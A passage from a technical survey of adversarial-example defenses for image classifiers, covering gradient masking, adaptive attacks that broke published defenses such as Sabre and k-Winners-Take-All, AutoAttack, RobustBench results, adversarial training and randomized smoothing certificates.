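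*Stochastic Activation Pruning for Robust Adversarial Defense* (2018), by Dhillon and colleagues, describes a method that randomly sets some of a network's activations to zero, with probabilities that depend on their size, and scales up the rest. Dhillon and colleagues had evaluated it only with one-step attacks. An attack that averaged gradients over several random versions of the network reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 9% at a perturbation budget of 0.015 and to 0% at 0.031.

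Carlini (2020) corrected that last result in *Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning*, reporting that he had reimplemented the defense incorrectly and that the original attack did not work on a correct version. A slightly adapted attack that also used BPDA still broke the defense, reducing accuracy to 0.1% with perturbations of up to 0.031.

### Vanishing and exploding gradients

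Some defenses run a long repeated computation on each image before classifying it. The gradient through such a loop is a product with one factor per round, so it can become too small or too large for an attacker to use. Over a hundred rounds, factors of 0.5 multiply to about 10⁻³⁰, and factors of 1.5 to about 4 × 10¹⁷.

Song and colleagues argued that adversarial examples mostly lie in regions where natural images are improbable. Their defense, PixelDefend, uses a generative model, which learns what the training images look like, to replace each input with a more probable image within the perturbation budget. They reported 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031, and dismissed attacks through the whole system because gradients would vanish and the attack would need too much computation. Athalye and colleagues used BPDA to avoid differentiating through the replacement step and reduced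 accuracy to 9%. Adding PixelDefend to an adversarially trained network gave no extra robustness. Athalye and colleagues also rejected the argument about computation, because making an attack take ten seconds instead of one does not make a defense more robust.

Another way around the loop is reparameterization. Suppose a defense g moves every input to the nearest point of some set, such as the set of natural-looking images. The attacker looks for a differentiable function h that produces only points already in the set, so that

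x = h(z) and g(h(z)) = h(z) for every z.

Because g does not change h(z), the attacker can leave g out and compute the gradient of f(h(z)) with respect to z. For example, if g moved every point in a plane to the nearest point on a circle of radius 1, h(z) could be (cos z, sin z), and the attacker would search over the angle z.

*Defense-GAN* (2018) was the natural target for this method. It trains a generator G that turns a random vector z into an image of a digit. To classify an image x, it uses gradient descent to find the z for which G(z) is closest to x, then classifies G(z). The generator is supposed to produce only ordinary digits, so the adversarial change should disappear.

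It does not always disappear, because the generator can also produce adversarial examples. Athalye and colleagues searched for them by minimizing

‖G(z) − x‖₂² + c · ℓ(G(z)),

where ℓ is small once the classifier gives the wrong label. They succeeded on every image, with an average change only 1.46 times as large as an undefended classifier required. If Defense-GAN always found the closest image exactly, its accuracy under this attack would be 0%.

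In practice, Defense-GAN's search is imperfect. It shifted the adversarial examples to slightly different images, which made the first attack fail. A second attack, which used BPDA, reduced accuracy to 55%. Defense-GAN was therefore protected by errors in its search rather than by the principle its designers had relied on, so there was little reason to expect the remaining 55% to last. A later version of *The Robust Manifold Defense* (2017) describes an attack that searches through the generator's images and averages over added noise, so that small errors in Defense-GAN's search no longer matter. Defense-GAN withstood only 3% of these attacks, and in another test its accuracy fell to 5%. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) lists it as broken.

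### Five warning signs of masked gradients

Athalye and colleagues list five results that suggest an attack has failed because of masked gradients:

1. A one-step attack does better than an iterative one. More steps should not hurt, so the iterative search has probably become stuck.
2. A black-box attack does better than a white-box attack.
3. An attack with no limit on the size of the change still fails on some images.
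4. Random sampling within the budget, with 100,000 tries or more, finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed.
5. A much larger budget does not make the attack much more successful.

Several of the nine papers contained such signs. Thermometer encoding did worse against transferred examples than against its own white-box attack. In the Defense-GAN paper, the Carlini–Wagner attack fooled even the most vulnerable model only 30% of the time, despite having no limit on the size of the change. Xie and colleagues got their lowest accuracy from the fast gradient sign method, a one-step attack. This comparison is less clear, because the fast gradient sign method uses the whole budget, while the Carlini–Wagner attack is designed to keep its changes small.

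In a second talk, Athalye and colleagues drew on these signs to recommend plotting accuracy against the size of the change to the image, checking that the attack has run for enough iterations, and trying attacks that don't use gradients.

The signs can also reveal unintentional masking. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) tested classifiers on voting data and found that some had zero gradients after training, while an attack on another did not steadily improve as the attack's budget grew. The models' predictions had become so confident that floating-point arithmetic rounded the gradients to zero, much as in defensive distillation. Modifying the loss function solved the problem.

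An evaluator who sees one of the signs should distrust the attack, but the absence of all of them is much weaker evidence that the attack is reliable. Athalye and colleagues warned that the list might not cover every case, but other researchers began to use it as a test that a defense could pass. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) cites eight papers that did so and gives a counterexample.

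Their counterexample is parametric noise injection, which adds random noise to a network's weights or activations:

ṽ = v + α · η.

Here v is the original value, η is the noise, and α is the noise strength, which the network learns during adversarial training. Popovic and colleagues trained a standard image classifier on 100 ImageNet classes, with and without the noise, and attacked it with changes of up to 4 steps on the 0–255 scale. Under projected gradient descent, the classifier kept 50.94% accuracy without noise and 60.60% with it. When the attack used EOT to average over the noise, the noisy classifier's accuracy fell to 44.50%, below that of the classifier without noise.

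In all sixteen combinations of noise type, budget and network that Popovic and colleagues tried, the noise raised accuracy against plain projected gradient descent but lowered it when the attack used EOT. The comparison is fair because the network without noise has the same gradient every time, so averaging would not have helped the attack on it. Popovic and colleagues rely on the paper that introduced the method for the claim that it shows none of the five warning signs, and their own results directly confirm only that iterative attacks beat one-step attacks. Still, an evaluator who saw no warning signs and skipped EOT would have wrongly concluded that the noise helped. They recommend adding EOT to the checklist but say that even this may not catch every case.

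Researchers still treat the absence of signs of gradient masking as evidence that gradients are not masked. *Fluently Lying* (2026), a study of an object detector, says the detector's gradients are probably not masked, partly because white-box attacks had a strong effect and transferred attacks had none. It leaves a full adaptive evaluation to future work.

Other recent papers test the gradient more directly. *DRIFT* (2025), which proposes a defense, uses BPDA and EOT and then checks whether the gradient correctly predicts how the loss changes when the image moves slightly. This check can detect a gradient that is wrong at a given image, but not a search that gets stuck while following correct gradients. *Keep It Real* (2025) replaced the gradient of a compression-based defense with random noise, and the attack did about as well as before, which suggests that the real gradient had given the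 attacker almost no useful information. Both checks are useful, but *Auto-ART* (2026), a synthesis of the literature, finds no single procedure that handles gradient masking across deterministic models, randomized models, models that combine text and images, and AI agents.

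## Defenses that failed despite adaptive tests or repeated repairs, 2020–2024

After the breaks of 2017 and 2018, researchers who proposed defenses began testing them with their own adaptive attacks. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reported that almost none did so in 2017, one third did in 2018 and nearly all did by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues still broke all thirteen of the recent defenses they attacked.

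### Thirteen defenses and the tests that missed their flaws

Tramèr and his co-authors chose thirteen defenses from three leading machine-learning conferences, each to illustrate a different idea, and reported every result. The teams behind twelve of the defenses confirmed that the new attacks worked, and the thirteenth team did not reply. According to the study, three of the thirteen papers contained no explicit adaptive test, so "nearly all" slightly overstates how many did.

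The table gives accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 unless a row says otherwise.

| Defense | Before the new attack | After it | Problem with the original test |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-Winners-Take-All | 50.0% | 0.16% | Relied on misleading gradients and weak transfer attacks |
| The Odds are Odd | 71.4% of attacks detected | 0% detected | Attack made the classifier suspiciously confident |
| Generative classifiers | Above 0% even at very large budgets | 0%, detector also evaded | Attacked four score terms when only one mattered |
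| Sparse Fourier transform | MNIST: over 75% with 55 pixels changed | About 15 changed pixels suffice, as with no defense | No adaptive test |
| Max-Mahalanobis loss | 24% | Under 0.5% | No adaptive test |
| Error-correcting codes | 57% | Under 5% | Numerically unstable gradients |
| Ensemble diversity | 48.4% (budget 0.01) | 0% | Too few steps |
| Mixed-precision ensemble (EMPIR) | 13.5% (budget 0.1) | 1.5% (budget 0.031) | No explicit adaptive test |
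| Temporal dependency (speech) | Even unlimited changes sometimes failed | 100% attack success | Probably a faulty implementation |
| Mixup inference | About 57% | 43.9% (42.5% with no defense) | Averaged finished attacks instead of gradients |
| ME-Net | 35%, or 50% with adversarial training | 15%, or 32% | Did not average over the randomness |
| Asymmetrical adversarial training | 30% and 55% (two versions) | 11% and 37% | Attack pursued the wrong goal |
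| Turning a Weakness into a Strength | Attack success of 8.5% or 32%, depending on the loss | 0%, with no attack detected | Four goals combined, nonstandard gradient steps |

None of the thirteen breaks needed a new technique. The ensemble-diversity defense trains several networks to disagree about the wrong classes. Its original team stopped their attacks after 10 steps. Larger steps cut accuracy from 48% to 26%, and running for 250 steps cut it to 10%. Three restarts lowered it to 7%, and a different kind of attack eliminated the remaining accuracy.

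One version of asymmetrical adversarial training trains a separate detector for each class and predicts the class whose detector gives the highest score. Its creators attacked it by maximizing the highest score among the wrong classes, but raising every score by the same amount also increases that number without changing the prediction. Tramèr and his co-authors instead picked one wrong class at a time and pushed its score above all the others. The defense kept 37% accuracy under this attack, so it provides some robustness, but less than its creators claimed and less than plain adversarial training.

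### k-Winners-Take-All

In most neural networks, a small change to the image changes each layer's output gradually. Xiao, Zhong and Zheng deliberately removed this property. Their k-Winners-Take-All function keeps the k largest outputs of a layer and sets the rest to zero:

φₖ(y)ⱼ = yⱼ if yⱼ is among the k largest entries of y, and 0 otherwise.

If a layer outputs 3.00, 2.99 and 1.00 and k is 1, the next layer receives 3.00, 0 and 0. If a tiny change to the image turns the first two outputs into 2.99 and 3.00, the next layer receives 0, 3.00 and 0, a very different input. With many such layers, small changes to the image make the loss jump up or down, seemingly at random. The gradient correctly describes the loss between jumps but gives no information about the loss after the next jump.

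Xiao's team reported 50.0% accuracy for an adversarially trained network with this function. They tested it with gradient attacks of 20 to 40 steps and with adversarial examples transferred from an independently trained copy, which they considered the strongest black-box attack. Tramèr and his co-authors disagreed that transfer was the strongest, because two networks of the same design can differ a great deal internally if they start from different random weights. They estimated that even the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half of the time, so the transfer test could hardly have refuted a claim of 50% accuracy.

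Their own attack estimated the overall slope of the loss from thousands of random points around the image, spread over distances comparable to the perturbation budget. At that scale, the jumps between plateaus average out and a general direction remains. They say the estimate needs only the model's outputs, although their printed formula averages gradients. The attack reduced accuracy to 0.16%. Adversarial training alone keeps over 40% on a network of the same design, so adding the function weakened a working defense, as thermometer encoding had done two years earlier.

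### The Odds are Odd

Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann proposed a detector based on the idea that random noise disturbs adversarial examples more than ordinary images. Suppose the classifier assigns image x to class y. Its margin over another class i is the difference between their logits, and the detector measures how far this margin drops when noise δ is added:

mᵢ(x) = z(x)_y − z(x)ᵢ, and dropᵢ(x) = mᵢ(x) − E[ mᵢ(x + δ) ].

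The detector rejects an image if adding noise lowers its margin by more than a threshold for any class. Suppose the threshold is 3 and an ordinary image has a margin of 10, or 9 with noise. The drop is 1, so the image passes. Projected gradient descent keeps raising the classifier's confidence in the wrong label, so its image might have a margin of 40 that falls to 25 with noise. The drop is 15, so the detector rejects the image. The Carlini–Wagner attack keeps its changes small, so its image ends up close to the boundary between two classes. The margin might be 0.1 and fall to −8 with noise, a drop of 8.1, so the detector rejects this image too.

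Roth's team tried an adaptive attack that combined projected gradient descent with expectation over transformation, so that the wrong label would persist under the noise. In the example, this might raise the noisy margin from 25 to 30, but the drop would still be 10. The attack accounted for the noise but still made the classifier far too confident.

Tramèr and colleagues gave the attack a different goal. They took an ordinary image x_t from another class and changed x until its logits matched those of x_t, by minimizing

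‖z(x') − z(x_t)‖₂².

If x_t has a margin of 10, the adversarial example also has a margin of about 10. These examples always fooled the classifier, and the detector caught only 17% of them, compared with the 71.4% that Roth's team had reported. When the attackers also averaged the new objective over the noise, detection fell to 0%, below the rate at which the detector rejects genuine images. They expected that copying logits would probably not work against an adversarially trained classifier, but did not test that combination.

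### Why accuracy above 10% can be impossible

Some published results can be rejected without running an attack. The error-correcting-codes defense in the table reported nearly 40% accuracy at a max-norm budget of 0.5, with pixel values from 0 to 1. This is impossible, because an attacker with that budget can set every pixel to 0.5, a uniform gray. For any original pixel value v between 0 and 1,

|v − 0.5| ≤ 0.5.

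A black pixel has to rise by 0.5, a white one has to fall by 0.5, and every other pixel needs a smaller change. A classifier has to give the gray picture some label, and if the ten classes are equally common, the label will be right for exactly one image in ten. Random guessing does no better, because the gray picture contains no trace of the original. Robust accuracy at this budget therefore cannot exceed 10% for any classifier, however its designers trained it. (If some classes are more common than others, the limit is the share of the most common one.)

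The error-correcting code defense passed its outputs through a series of exponentials and logarithms that made the gradients numerically unstable, although the paper had cited the fall in accuracy at large perturbation budgets as evidence against gradient masking. Removing the unnecessary operations brought accuracy below 20% at a budget of 0.031, and repeated attacks targeting each wrong class brought it below 5%.

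### Sabre

In 2024 the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy (S&P), a leading computer-security conference, accepted a paper with the same kind of impossible result. In it, Diallo and Patras proposed Sabre, which filters noise out of an input before an adversarially trained network classifies it. They reported that the best attacks on CIFAR-10 succeeded 11% of the time at a budget of 8 steps, compared with 29% against the best earlier defense.

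*Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (Carlini, 2024) cites a claimed accuracy of about 92.66% at a budget of 0.5. Carlini's blog post, *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024*, gives the claim as "over 60%" on MNIST. Both figures are far above 10%. Sabre's claimed accuracy on a speech dataset was 83.57% on unaltered recordings and 95.68% under a 20-step attack.

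Carlini found the cause in the evaluation code. Sabre's filter was already differentiable, but the code wrapped it in BPDA, which substitutes an approximate gradient for a missing one. The wrapper therefore replaced a useful gradient with a worse one. Carlini removed it by changing one line, and accuracy fell to 0% on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

Diallo and Patras accepted this result and released new code that first rounded the pixel values. They said that rounding had always been part of Sabre and that they had left it out of the paper as an unimportant detail. Their rounding function was meant to have a usable gradient, but a bug made its slope negative almost everywhere, so the gradient pointed away from the adversarial examples. Carlini's second attack put a BPDA wrapper around this function and succeeded on every CIFAR-10 image, although he had to train the model himself.

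On MNIST, where the new code rounded every pixel to 0 or 1, the attack succeeded on only 21% of images. Rounding protects these images because most pixels in a handwritten digit are close to black or white, and a change of 0.3 to a black pixel rounds back to 0. But other researchers had reported in 2017 that rounding alone limited attacks to a 13% success rate, so Sabre with rounding did worse than rounding without Sabre. With rounding to one decimal instead, the attack succeeded on every MNIST image.

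Carlini spent six weeks asking for details of a further fix, and also appealed to the conference's program chairs, before publishing his findings on May 6, 2024. Later that month, Diallo and Patras released a third version, with about 300 lines of changes and a trained CIFAR-10 model. The model appeared to keep 90% accuracy under attack because the defense rounded its inputs to eight levels, which made the gradient exactly zero. Carlini ignored the rounding while searching for adversarial examples and restored it for the final test, in which the model's accuracy was 0%.

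The fourth version, released on June 4, had no rounding at all. Diallo and Patras said that it matched their original experiments, although they had earlier told Carlini that rounding was necessary and had been left out of the first release by accident. Carlini said that it couldn't be the original code, because the standard attack now raised accuracy to 100% where the paper had reported 93%. When he reversed the direction of the attack's steps, accuracy fell to 4%. This break is the least well understood of the four, because Carlini did not establish why the gradients pointed backward, and Diallo and Patras had not checked the adversarial examples he sent them.

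They did reply to his criticisms of the original evaluation. They agreed that the gray-image argument about accuracy at a budget of 0.5 was "theoretically sound" but said it did not guarantee that any attack would find such a change. That is true, and it explains how they could have measured such high accuracy, but it also means that the accuracy was high because their attacks were weak and is no evidence of robustness.

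Sabre's developers attributed its higher accuracy under attack than without one to its filter, which filters more strongly when there is more noise and so also reduces noise in the original recordings. Carlini replied that, in that case, leaving the input unchanged would have been a stronger attack than the ones they used. The developers also said that by "adaptive attacks" they had meant choosing the best of several existing attacks for each input, and that designing an attack specifically against Sabre was outside the scope of their work. None of the attacks took Sabre's design into account, so the evaluation was static.

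The paper compared Sabre with ME-Net, which also processes images before classifying them and was one of the thirteen defenses broken in 2020. Diallo and Patras knew ME-Net had been broken and said they included it only as a benchmark. They did not try a similar attack on Sabre.

### Ensemble Everything Everywhere

Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) supported their claim more carefully in *Ensemble everything everywhere*. Their defense gives a network four copies of each image at different resolutions, with random noise, shifts and color changes. It also attaches a small classifier to many of the inner layers, because an attack that fools the last layer often leaves earlier layers unaffected.

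A method called CrossMax combines these classifiers. It subtracts each layer's highest logit from all of that layer's logits, then subtracts each class's highest remaining score across the layers. For each class, it then takes the median or third-highest score instead of the average. Suppose two layers give "cat" and "dog" logits of (5, 2) and (4, 2), while an attack has pushed a third layer to (0, 20). Averaging gives "cat" 3 and "dog" 8, so "dog" wins. With CrossMax, the first subtraction gives (0, −3), (0, −2) and (−20, 0), and the second changes nothing because the highest score for each class is already 0. The medians are 0 for "cat" and −2 for "dog", so "cat" wins despite the overconfident third layer.

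At a budget of 8 steps, Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported about 72% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, without any adversarial training. A little adversarial training raised these to 78% and 51%, against previous bests of 73.71% and 42.67%. They tested with AutoAttack, a standardized suite of attacks, including its version for randomized models. They also showed that attacks on their network changed images in ways people could interpret. For example, an attack allowed to make large changes turned a pear into two apples. They hypothesized that a model with this property would also be robust.

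In November 2024, Zhang, Nikolić, Carlini and Tramèr reported reducing the defense's accuracy to nearly zero. Fort tried to reproduce the attack and found that it exceeded the perturbation limit. The attack ran for up to 20 rounds, and each round allowed a change of 8 steps from the previous round's output instead of from the original image, so the total change could reach 160 steps out of 255 (Fort, 2025, *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*). Zhang confirmed the error in an email, and Tramèr apologized publicly.

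The corrected evaluation is *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* by Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), who include a second team that had attacked the defense independently. The combined group trained the defense with the released code and tested it on 100 images from each dataset, so the results are uncertain by about two percentage points.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-100 accuracy |
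|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| Projected gradient descent with many steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| The same, computed on a copy without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Also averaged over the randomness | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| Also with more steps and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Better of two strong attacks for each image | 10.9% | 13.6% |

The largest single drop in accuracy on CIFAR-10 came from replacing CrossMax with a plain average during the attack. Under CrossMax, the layer that supplies the deciding score keeps changing as the attacker alters the image. Fort and Lakshminarayanan had considered this an advantage, but it also masks gradients. The attackers therefore found adversarial examples on the averaged version and transferred them to the real defense.

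An existing test would have revealed the problem with the original evaluation. In this test, an evaluator retrains the model's last layer so that every image is certain to have an adversarial example nearby, then runs the original attack. Zhang and colleagues found that the attack succeeded in only 60% of these cases, so its failures against the real defense were weak evidence of robustness.

Fort maintains that the defense has meaningful robustness. In a preliminary test of a stronger model than the one first attacked, he measured over 20% accuracy on CIFAR-100 under properly limited adaptive attacks, well below the 48% first reported. Zhang and colleagues could not test the strongest models in the original paper because neither the models nor their training code was public.

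He also questions whether every successful attack is a mistake by the model. At a lecture, he showed the audience two attacked images and a short list of labels. Most people agreed with the model that a picture of a house showed a road and a picture of the sea showed a mountain. If a change of 8 steps can alter what people see, the usual definition of an adversarial example counts some reasonable answers as errors. Two small, blurry images and a restricted choice of labels aren't enough to establish how often this happens. Zhang and colleagues found that only some of their own adversarial changes were interpretable, and they note that ME-Net had also produced interpretable changes but had little robustness.

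## Adversarial training and certified defenses, which survived

Two kinds of image-classifier defense have kept most or all of the robustness their developers claimed. Athalye and colleagues could not break adversarial training in 2018, and stronger attacks have so far lowered its accuracy under attack by only a few percentage points. Certified defenses come with a proof that no change to an image within a given limit can alter the classifier's answer.

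### The min-max objective

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the loss small on the training images. Mądry and colleagues look for weights that make it small on the worst allowed version of each image:

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

E is the average over images x with labels y, and S is the set of allowed changes, such as those that alter each pixel value by at most 8 steps. The inner maximization attacks the network, and the outer minimization trains it. If the true inner maximum were small enough for every image, no attack within S could succeed. Projected gradient descent only approximates this maximum, so adversarial training does not provide that guarantee.

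At each training step, the developer attacks a batch of images using the network's current weights, then updates the weights by training on the attacked images with their correct labels. This update treats the worst perturbation δ as fixed, although it depends on the weights. Danskin's theorem justifies this shortcut when the function is smooth and the maximum is exact. Neither condition holds for neural networks, but Mądry and colleagues found that the loss under attack still fell steadily.

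Training on a stored collection of attacks is much weaker than recomputing them during training, because an attack computed for old weights may be harmless to new ones. For example, suppose a classifier multiplies two inputs by weights, adds the results and is correct if the sum is positive. With the input (1, 1) and weights 3 and −2, the sum is 1. If each input value may change by up to 0.5, the best attack is (0.5, 1.5), which gives −1.5. The developer stores this example and trains on it until the weights are −1 and 2. The stored example now gives 2.5, higher than the original input, but a new attack, (1.5, 0.5), gives −0.5. Recomputing the attack would reveal this and push the weights toward values such as 1 and 1, for which even the worst allowed input gives 1.

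Mądry and colleagues saw similar failures in real networks. Networks trained on the fast gradient sign method at large budgets overfitted to those one-step examples and had no robustness to projected gradient descent. They also report that training on adversarial examples from other networks, as an earlier defense did, does not effectively protect against a white-box attacker. Some later language-model defenses made the same mistake of training on fixed attacks.

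Even recomputed attacks can be too weak. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) compares one-step and ten-step training on CIFAR-100 at four budgets.

At the three smaller budgets, the two methods differed by about one percentage point. At the largest budget, accuracy under attack was 0% for the network with one-step training and 4.13% for the one with ten-step training.

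Adversarial training works only if the network is large enough. When Mądry and colleagues trained very small networks against projected gradient descent, the networks gave every image the same label, although ordinary training produced accurate classifiers of the same size.

### AutoAttack and worst-case scoring

Robust accuracies from different papers are comparable only if the attacks were equally strong. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning for each new defense.

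Two of the four attacks are versions of projected gradient descent with different loss functions. Both start with large steps, and whenever progress stalls, they halve the step size and return to the best point so far. The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest change that alters the label. The fourth, Square Attack, tries random changes and keeps those that help. It uses only the model's outputs, so it still works when the gradients are useless.

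One of the gradient attacks uses a new loss, the difference of logits ratio:

DLR = −( z_y − maxᵢ≠y zᵢ ) / ( z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎ ).

Here z_y is the correct class's logit, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest logits. If the logits are 10, 7 and 4 and the first class is correct, the loss is −3/6 = −0.5. Multiplying every logit by 100 gives −300/600, which is the same. Inflating the logits, as defensive distillation did, therefore can't by itself defeat this loss. AutoAttack uses a variant that targets one wrong class at a time. On one CIFAR-10 network with very large logits, accuracy under attack was 79.67% with the ordinary loss and 41.16% with the new one.

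AutoAttack counts an image as correct only if the model classifies it correctly under all four attacks, as Carlini and colleagues recommend. Suppose a model correctly classifies all four images in a test set. Attack A fools it on images 1 and 2, and attack B fools it on images 2 and 3. Each attack alone leaves 50% accuracy, but the model classifies only image 4 correctly under both, so the robust accuracy is 25%.

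Croce and Hein tested 49 deterministic models from recent papers. For all but one, they measured lower robust accuracy than the paper had reported. The drop exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 models and 30 points for 8. For the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues, robust accuracy fell only from 47.04% to 44.04%. Several newer defenses that had been presented as state of the art were less robust than that network.

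The k-Winners-Take-All defense shows why Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack only as a minimal test. The defense's reported accuracy under attack was 52.4%, but AutoAttack's four attacks together reduced accuracy to 18.50%. Square Attack alone reduced it to 20.44%, while FAB failed on every image that the network classified correctly. Tramèr and colleagues designed an attack for this defense and reduced accuracy to 0.16% on another network that used it. AutoAttack is still a static evaluation, although a much stronger one than earlier papers typically used.

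### Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 since 2018

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, lists each model's accuracy under AutoAttack next to its lowest accuracy under any known attack. It excludes defenses that use randomness or run an optimization loop on each input, because these often only mask gradients. It also invites outside researchers to submit adaptive attacks, partly so that developers don't just design defenses to beat AutoAttack.

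The table follows the leaderboard's best results at a max-norm budget of 8/255, using the lowest known accuracy for each model. The second entry used a nearly identical budget of 0.031. The numbers in a WideResNet's name are its depth and width, in that order.

| Year | Network | Additional training images | Accuracy without attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | WideResNet-34-10 (Mądry and colleagues) | None | 87.14% | 44.04% |
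| 2019 | WideResNet-34-10 | None | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| 2019 | WideResNet-28-10 | Unlabeled images | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| 2020 | WideResNet-70-16 | Extra data | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| 2023 | WideResNet-70-16 | 50 million synthetic | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| 2024 | WideResNet-94-16 | 300 million synthetic | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The 2024 model was still the best in April 2026. The first gain, of 9 points, came with a new loss function that balances accuracy on ordinary and attacked images, and it required neither more data nor a larger network.

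After that, data made the largest difference. The 2020 entry's team also submitted the same design trained without extra data, which reached 57.14%, and a smaller network trained with extra data, which reached 62.76%. In that comparison, the extra data added almost 9 points and the larger network about 3.

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained the current best model. They found that earlier teams' networks were too large for their datasets. Using the same computation as the 2023 model in the table, they trained a network less than a third its size on more images and reached 71.59%. Better synthetic images also helped, and a network trained only on synthetic images reached 71.7%. The 73.71% model needed a larger network, more images and more computation, with over 10²¹ arithmetic operations for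 training.

One leaderboard entry adds MeanSparse to the best model, raising its AutoAttack score from 73.71% to 75.28%. MeanSparse suppresses small variations in a trained network's inner features. An adaptive attack that used BPDA reduced the score to 73.10%, slightly below the score without MeanSparse. The same thing happened with another CIFAR-10 network and on CIFAR-100, where RobustBench lists 42.66% without MeanSparse and 42.25% with it. The apparent gains came from a weakness in AutoAttack. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) still describes the MeanSparse model as the most robust and gives only the 75.28% figure.

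### A predicted ceiling near 90%

Bartoldson and colleagues also estimated how far more data, larger networks and more computation could take adversarial training. They trained networks with 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million synthetic images and fitted the loss with

L(N, D) = A/N^α + B/D^β + E.

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training images. The first two terms shrink as N and D grow, but E remains. B and E also depend on the quality of the synthetic images. The formula predicts that robust accuracy levels off near 90% even with perfect synthetic images. Reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 modern processors by the study's estimate. That is around a billion times the computation used for the best model, so the prediction extrapolates far beyond the data.

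A small experiment with people supports the ceiling. Three members of the research team labeled the 2,629 attacked images that the best model had misclassified. Assuming they would have labeled all the remaining images correctly, their average accuracy on the full test set would be 90.46%. This is probably an overestimate, since people also make some mistakes on easy images.

The team judged 727 (28%) of the 2,629 images the model misclassified to be invalid, because the attack had made the original object unrecognizable or had created a clear picture of something else. This supports Fort's suspicion that some successful attacks change what people see. But excluding the invalid images only raises the model's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%, and the estimate for people rises to 96.46%, so most of the gap between them remains.

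### Randomized smoothing

A better attack may still break an adversarially trained network. A certified defense rules this out for a particular image and set of changes. By 2019, exact methods could check only networks of moderate size, and faster methods sometimes failed to certify images that were safe. Randomized smoothing works with networks of any size because it doesn't analyze the network.

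The method starts with any classifier f and builds a smoothed classifier g. To classify an image x, g adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of x, runs f on each copy and returns the most common label. Let pA be the probability of the most common label and pB that of the runner-up. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that g gives the same answer for every change whose ℓ2 size is below

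R = (σ/2) ( Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB) ).

Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability p. With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, Φ⁻¹(pA) and Φ⁻¹(pB) are about 1.28 and −1.28, so R = 0.25 × 2.56 = 0.64.

The proof is easiest to follow with two classes. An attacker who adds δ to the image moves the center of the noise from x to x + δ. The defender knows only that f returns label A for 90% of the noisy copies around x, so the proof considers the worst possible f with that property. This worst case has a flat boundary at right angles to δ, with label A on the side the attacker is moving away from. After the move, the probability of A is

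Φ( Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖₂/σ ).

For a change of size 0.5, this is Φ(0.28), or about 61%, so the answer is still A. At 0.64 it falls to 50%. Any other f with the same pA gives A at least as high a probability, so no change smaller than 0.64 can alter the answer.

The proof uses no attack or gradient, so gradient masking cannot inflate the certified radius. Xie and colleagues' defense also randomized each image, by resizing it, but it had no such proof, and attackers broke it by averaging gradients over the randomness.

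In practice, nobody can compute pA exactly for a neural network. The defender estimates it from a sample of noisy copies and uses a cautious lower bound, so the certificate has a small, chosen probability of being wrong. If all of 1,000 noisy copies get label A, then pA is at least 0.993 with 99.9% confidence, which certifies a radius of about 1.23 for σ = 0.5. Certifying a larger radius at the same noise level takes more copies.

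Cohen and colleagues certified correct answers for 49% of ImageNet images at a radius of 0.5 and 12% at a radius of 3.0. In his 2022 talk *A crisis in adversarial machine learning*, Carlini named certified robustness on ImageNet as the result that had surprised him most.

### What a certificate does not cover

The certificate for Gaussian noise covers only an ℓ2 ball. A radius of 1.0 allows a change of 255 steps to one pixel or 8 steps to each of 1,000 pixels. Spread over all 150,528 values of a 224-by-224 color image, it allows less than one step per value. An attacker with a max-norm budget of 4 steps, the standard one for ImageNet on RobustBench, can make a change of about 6 in ℓ2 distance, far outside that radius. Cohen and colleagues also proved that no larger region can be certified from pA and pB alone. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022)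 describes work that uses other noise distributions to certify regions of different shapes.

A certificate also guarantees only that the answer stays the same within some radius, not that it is correct. *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) exploits this by searching for adversarial images to which a smoothed classifier gives a wrong but certified label. A system that accepted every certified answer would accept these wrong labels too. For this reason, Cohen and colleagues count an image toward certified accuracy only if its label is correct.

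### Accuracy, other kinds of change, and cost

Both approaches reduce accuracy on unaltered images. Mądry and colleagues trained a network that reached 95.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with ordinary training and 87.3% with adversarial training. Bunzel compared RobustBench models with ordinary models of the same or a similar design and found average losses of 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 17.5 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet. About half of these comparisons use a similar design because no figure was available for the exact one. With exact matches only, the CIFAR-100 loss falls to 14 points, while the other two barely change.

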